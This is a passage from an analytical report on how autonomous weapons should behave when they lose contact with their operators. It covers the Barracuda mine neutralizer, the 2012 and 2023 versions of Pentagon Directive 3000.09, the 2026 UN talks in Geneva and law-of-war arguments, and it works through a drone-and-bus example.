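Raytheon won its first contract for the Barracuda mine neutralizer in 2018, and the design passed its critical review in March 2023, according to ASDNews' *Raytheon Completes Hydrodynamic Testing for the Barracuda* (2024). Low-rate production was then scheduled to begin in 2027. In early tests in Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island, a cable still connected the Barracuda to its controlling craft, as Seapower's *Sea-Air-Space* reported. In an open-water demonstration in July 2025, it navigated and identified targets by itself. Seapower's *RTX's Raytheon Demonstrates Autonomous Capabilities of Its Barracuda Mine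 Neutralizer* calls it the first untethered system of its kind, which probably means that it has no cable to the launching craft. A person still makes the final decision to destroy the mine.

If the link fails before the operator answers, the Navy may lose the device, but the mine will still be there for the next one, whereas an FPV crew that holds back from a moving truck may never see it again. The designers of a mine destroyer therefore give up little by making "do nothing" the rule for a lost link.

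Confirmation before detonation guards against blowing up a rock, a wreck or a pipeline, but the mistake most likely to kill people is leaving a real mine behind because the software misclassified it as a rock. A navy worried about casualties should therefore put at least as much human effort into reviewing the contacts the software rejected as into the final confirmation.

More autonomous launchers could lengthen the communication chain to a human reviewer. Hill (2026) reports in *Hadalus UUV launches MCM effects in US Navy exercise* that a very large underwater vehicle released mine-countermeasure payloads. A submerged launcher has no radio link, so unless it surfaces or releases a buoy, it would have to send any request for approval by sound first.

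### Targets that wait

A photo preview takes eight minutes to send at 35 bit/s, in which time a truck at 50 kilometres an hour drives 6.5 kilometres. A mine on the bottom or on a mooring stays in place, so the time test sets hardly any deadline, and the reviewer can ask for a better picture or a second pass from another angle. Drifting mines are an exception, because a one-knot current would move a mine about 240 metres in the same eight minutes, and the vehicle would have to search for it again.

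Delay matters even when mines are stationary. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) relays the *Financial Times*' account of a four-month American operation after war with Iran began in February 2026. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched with sonar, and then divers or robots destroyed the suspected mines. The International Maritime Organization said in June that there were about 80 mines in key shipping lanes. If a search of such lanes produced 1,000 contacts, sending one preview of each at 35 bit/s would take more than five days, and sending a compressed sonar chip of each would take about a day and a half. Those delays are tolerable in a four-month operation, but not when a convoy is due the next day.

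The larger problem in the strait was that Iran could lay new mines. According to the US military, American forces on 30 August struck Iranian rocket launchers that were preparing to fire mines into the water. Even an accurate sonar image from the day before would not show a mine laid overnight. Lanes under this threat need repeated searches, and the review of each search has to finish before the next one starts.

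As with hunting sea mines, a slow link is enough for clearing landmines and unexploded shells and for inspecting a harbour floor or seabed cable, because the object will look the same when the reviewer's answer arrives. Intercepting drones or missiles, hunting submarines and attacking moving vehicles do not allow that delay.

Buildings and depots fall in between. A bridge or an ammunition store doesn't move, so analysts can take days to identify it from pictures sent over a poor link. But people come and go around it, as customers did at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Checking for them requires a picture taken in the last seconds before the strike, which no link in the table's left-hand columns could deliver.

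## Rules for weapons that lose their operator: Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

When a weapon loses its link, doing nothing is a bigger drawback against moving targets than against sea mines, and governments have tried to decide in advance what a weapon may do without its operator. The US policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which binds only US forces. Governments have also discussed international rules at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade but have not agreed on any binding ones.

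An example shows how these rules differ. A pilot locks a drone onto a military truck from 500 metres away, and a jammer cuts the link when the drone is 300 metres from the truck. The drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour, so it will reach the truck in 11 seconds. Five seconds before it arrives, a bus pulls up beside the truck.

### The sentence about lost communications

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that later versions keep. It also covered lost links for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. If such a weapon was part of an uncrewed vehicle, designers had to ensure that it would not select and attack other targets when communications degraded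 or failed. A 2017 amendment made only administrative changes and kept this requirement.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits the 2012 sentence about drones that lose their link. That sentence set a condition for skipping a special review by three senior officials. A drone that could choose its own targets once a jammer cut the link did not meet the condition, but the officials could still approve it after reviews before development and again before fielding. Removing the sentence therefore did not lift a complete ban on such drones.

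The 2023 definitions have nearly the same effect. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that is flown by a pilot until the link fails and then selects and attacks targets on its own has such a mode, so it needs senior approval even if its crews never expect to use that mode. Commanders may not modify a weapon in the field to work that way without the same approval, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

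Still, the deletion removed a useful rule. The 2012 sentence covered how a weapon behaves when its link fails, while the 2023 definition depends on what its makers intend. Suppose a drone's tracker loses the target truck behind some trees and locks onto the next vehicle that looks similar. Nobody intended that, so the drone remains semi-autonomous. Under the 2012 text, a tester could have cut the link, watched this happen and argued that the design broke a specific rule. A tester today has to rely on the general duty to keep failures rare, and people can disagree about how rare is enough.

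| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its link | Must not pick new targets, unless senior officials approve | No separate rule, but a mode for picking new targets makes the weapon autonomous |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Weapon cannot stay within those limits | End the engagement or seek operator input | End the engagement or obtain operator input |
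| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |

### What the 2023 text requires when contact fails

The directive's limits on time and area come closest to a rule for lost links. A weapon has to complete its engagement within the time and place its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Paul Scharre, who worked on the 2012 version at the Pentagon, wrote notes on the new text for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2023). He points out that the limit on area is new and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

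The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters for a weapon that has lost its data link, though it may have been made only for style. Such a weapon can seek input by sending a request that nobody receives, but it cannot obtain any. Read literally, the 2023 wording means that its only option is to stop once it has passed its limits.

However, losing the link does not by itself trigger this duty. A drone that loses contact may carry on if it stays within its time and area. The directive leaves the size of that area to the people who use the weapon, so the protection depends on how tightly a commander draws it. A truck can cover 500 metres while a drone flies its last kilometre. A limit of 300 metres around the point of lock-on would stop the drone from following the truck into the next village, but a limit of 2 kilometres would not.

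The directive's definition of failure lists degraded communications, jamming and decoys among the causes. Designers therefore have to account for jamming, and testers have to try the weapon against an enemy's likely countermeasures. But the same definition explains that minimising failures does not mean reducing the risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". An American program may therefore choose a riskier fallback than the Navy's mine destroyer needs, provided that the number of unintended engagements stays acceptable. These include attacks that cause more harm to bystanders than the law of war or the commander's intent allows, so killing a busload of passengers could count as one.

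The 2023 text is weakest on lost links in its treatment of supervised weapons. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but a person can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Such weapons skip senior review when they defend against sudden or massed attacks, since an incoming missile leaves no time for a referral. In 2012 the exemption covered only the defense of crewed bases and vehicles, where the supervisor could often be on site. The 2023 version extends it to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and to networked defenses located away from the base they protect. Those supervisors depend on a data link. If jamming cuts the link, they can no longer stop the weapon, but the exemption still applies because the definition depends on how the weapon was designed. The exemption covers only materiel targets, which reduces the risk to people but does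 not eliminate it.

### The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous

An operator may select a single target or a group, and the Department of Defense gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, does not count as a "specific target group". If a pilot selects a column of four trucks and the drone loses its link, it may hit any of the four and remain semi-autonomous. A drone instructed to hit any truck of that model in the valley is autonomous. The Russian Molniya drones that reportedly looked for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia would also count as autonomous, if investigators are right about their software.

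Homing weapons that find their target only after launch are harder to classify. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when the weapon's sensor switches on. A drone that flies for a minute with its camera off, then turns it on above an otherwise empty track, might meet that test, while the same drone above a busy road would not. The classification therefore depends partly on traffic that the crew may not be able to see.

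The senior officials can still approve weapons classed as autonomous. Before development, they have to verify that the design and planned use account for risks to objects other than the target. Before fielding, they also need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming would matter against an enemy that repaints its trucks every few weeks. But the officials approve a type of weapon for a kind of mission without seeing the individual vehicles it might attack, and years may pass between their decision and an attack.

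### Whether a cable takes a drone outside the directive

The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, and gives laser- and wire-guided munitions as examples. The exclusion dates from 2012, long before either side in Ukraine flew FPV drones on glass fiber, but it fits a fiber-linked FPV drone well if a pilot steers it all the way to impact. It fits a one-way drone flown by hand over radio equally well, because the exclusion depends on manual guidance and wire is only one of the directive's examples.

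The directive's rules for semi-autonomous weapons should apply to a fiber-optic drone with lock-on software, because nobody is guiding the drone by hand once the software steers. A reusable bomber on a cable probably falls outside the exclusion too, because it is a platform that drops munitions, and the directive covers armed platforms that people operate remotely.

The exclusion reduces human control only a little, since the pilot is watching until the fiber breaks. In the example, a fiber pilot would see the bus and could turn away, as the law of war would require if the harm to the passengers looked excessive compared with the value of the truck. But the directive's requirements for testing and clear controls do not apply to these drones.

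The directive also does not cover unarmed platforms. On its face, it therefore does not require anyone to test a surveillance drone's on-board screening software, even if a strike crew relies on what the drone sends.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on *The Washington Post*. The deadline passed in September without a public text, and no news of one had followed by early December, so the 2023 version still appears to apply.

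Definitions will probably matter more in the new version than any sentence about communications. If a model of tank counted as a specific target group, a drone that lost its link and then searched for that model would be classed as semi-autonomous and would no longer need senior review. Dropping the duty to end an engagement that exceeds its limits would similarly remove a check on weapons that have passed review. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need only an update, although people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

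### The drafts in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group drafted what its chair called "a set of elements of an instrument", according to a UN transcript. The group's mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding.

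The drafts relied on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without it. The December 2025 version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), kept the phrase and also called on states not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, apart from small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures.

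Whether such control includes the power to step in after launch depends on what "context" means. A government that expects heavy jamming can argue that the context makes contact impossible and that careful planning is enough control. Critics can answer that the presence of civilians is also part of the context and calls for more contact. The phrase attracted support partly because it allows both readings.

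Negotiators deleted wording on predictability from the UN text, restored it, and then deleted it again. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the drafters had deleted a requirement that the effects of these weapons be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for them. By August the text again contained a similar requirement, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supported in a working paper, along with a paragraph that set out practical measures for human judgement and control. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reports that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the last 15 hours of the September session and deleted the words "predictable and reliable".

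The same revision removed the clause that came closest to requiring referral to a human. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes it as a requirement that humans review the targets that artificial intelligence selects. Tan reports that this review would have come before the strike. Tan also reports that the US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, where smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. All three reports rely on *The Washington Post*, which based its account on documents and three unnamed people.

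That clause would have made the data link a legal matter as well as a technical one. A weapon that picked a new target after losing its link could not have attacked until a person had seen the target, so it would have had to stop or find a way to send an image chip. This was probably a strong reason for governments that develop weapons for jammed battlefields to oppose the clause.

The group adopted its report on 4 September. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the word "capable" makes this definition very broad. A drone with a search mode would count even on flights where the link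 holds and the pilot chooses every target, much as it would under the American directive.

Sari also notes that earlier drafts referred to functionally integrated components, and that the new wording could cover much looser networks. If a surveillance drone spots a truck, a distant server classifies it and an attack drone hits it, the three might count as one autonomous weapon. The parts in such a network may change from one strike to the next. Sari thinks states might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon.

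Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The convention's members met in November to decide whether to start negotiating.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the bargaining at the UN talks. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules. A clear majority of states first backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. At around 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those terms, and by 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

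ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the experts have until 2028 to work on a possible accord. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate. The conference left open whether the result will be binding, and any member can block it. For now, no treaty deals specifically with weapons that lose their operator, so armies have to apply the general law of war.

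### Is a decision made before the link fails enough?

The general law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. These duties appear in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts similar duties.

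People who think prior human judgment is enough rely on the word "feasible". They argue that a crew that has lost its link cannot look again, and that the law does not demand the impossible. It judges commanders on what they knew when they decided, as with artillery. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article, makes a related argument about the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. It accepts that this duty limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons, but holds that the duty cannot support a blanket ban on them.

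They also have a practical argument against requiring a live link. If every attack had to stop when the link dropped, an enemy could gain legal protection for a truck by switching on a jammer. The attacker might then use artillery, which is less precise. A working link also doesn't guarantee good judgment, as the Uruzgan strike showed.

Critics reply that jamming is foreseeable. Jajcay's team in the Donbas lost about a third of its flights to enemy jammers, so a commander on such a front should expect that the link may be lost. If nobody will be able to check the target at the end of the flight, the commander can still feasibly choose a different weapon, a quieter road or no attack. On this view, commanders must judge what is feasible before launch as well as when the link is lost.

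The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, published at West Point, describes the legal duty of verification more precisely. Verification includes gathering information about a target, assessing how reliable that information is, and deciding the target's legal status. The attacker must also confirm that the thing it has judged is the thing it will hit. The duty applies to a specific person or object, so knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the vehicle in front of a sensor is a launcher and not an ice-cream van.

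A pilot who confirms a truck before lock-on can meet this duty if the picture is good enough. Lawyers disagree about whether a person may lawfully approve only a class of targets, as happens with a weapon that searches for its own targets. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that the ban on indiscriminate attacks requires a weapon that an attacker can direct at a "specific military objective", and that some argue a class of targets qualifies while others reject this reading. The Pentagon's definition treats a weapon as autonomous if its operator approves only a class of targets, but this does not settle the legal question.

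The Red Cross has proposed a middle course since 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict. It would restrict the rest to certain kinds of military object, to limited areas and periods, and to places without civilians, and would require that people can intervene in time. The limits on area and period work without a data link and can greatly reduce the chance of a mistaken attack. The hypothetical classifier from earlier mistakenly accepts 2 percent of civilian vehicles as targets. If it examines 20 of them in ten minutes, it has a 33 percent chance of accepting at least one. If it searches for an hour and examines 120, the chance is 91 percent.

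Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that autonomous weapons threaten at least six basic obligations and principles of human rights law, including the right to life. Some of that objection would remain even if the software made fewer mistakes than a person.

A commander who approves a search and then loses contact with the weapon is exercising judgment only if the weapon will behave roughly as expected. Predictability should therefore matter most to governments that rely on decisions made before launch, yet those most willing to do so also worked to delete "predictable and reliable" from the UN text. They can answer that the American directive already requires weapons to function as anticipated against an adapting enemy. That answer will be weaker if the revised directive drops the requirement, and the directive also binds nobody outside the United States.

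### The bus beside the truck

In the example, the drone might hit the truck while the bus is beside it, or its tracker might slip onto the bus. If the drone has a search mode, it might lose the truck behind the bus and pick another vehicle.

| Rule | Hits the truck, with the bus beside it | Tracker slips onto the bus | Search mode picks another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 directive | Lost-link sentence does not forbid it | Arguably breaks the lost-link sentence | Needs senior approval |
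| 2023 directive | May continue within its time and area limits | A failure that designers must make rare | Needs senior approval |
| General law of war | Depends on what harm the crew could expect at lock-on | Depends on whether the crew could foresee the error | Disputed, because nobody verified this vehicle |
| UN review clause, now deleted | Probably no effect, since a person chose the truck | Unclear | No attack without a working link |
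| Red Cross proposals | Probably no effect on a simple lock-on drone | Probably no effect | No attack on a road that civilians use |

The outcome in the first column is the most likely, and the rules affect it least. They mainly govern who chooses the target, and here a person properly chose a military truck. The passengers' protection depends on the crew taking care before lock-on, for example by not attacking beside a bus stop.

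Software could also help without a link. The 2023 directive mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and a commander could make the absence of civilian vehicles one of them. Five seconds before impact, the drone is about 140 metres away. The bus would be about 43 pixels wide in the image from the sharper camera in the earlier examples, more than three times what a person needs to identify a vehicle. If the software took one second to recognise the bus and the drone then accelerated sideways at 1 g for two seconds, it would miss the bus by about 60 metres.

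Such a rule would have drawbacks. An enemy who learned of it could park buses beside trucks, which the law of war forbids but armies sometimes do, or paint trucks to look like buses. The software would also call off some good attacks by mistake. A drone that turned away would still have to come down somewhere with its explosive charge on board, and nobody could choose where.
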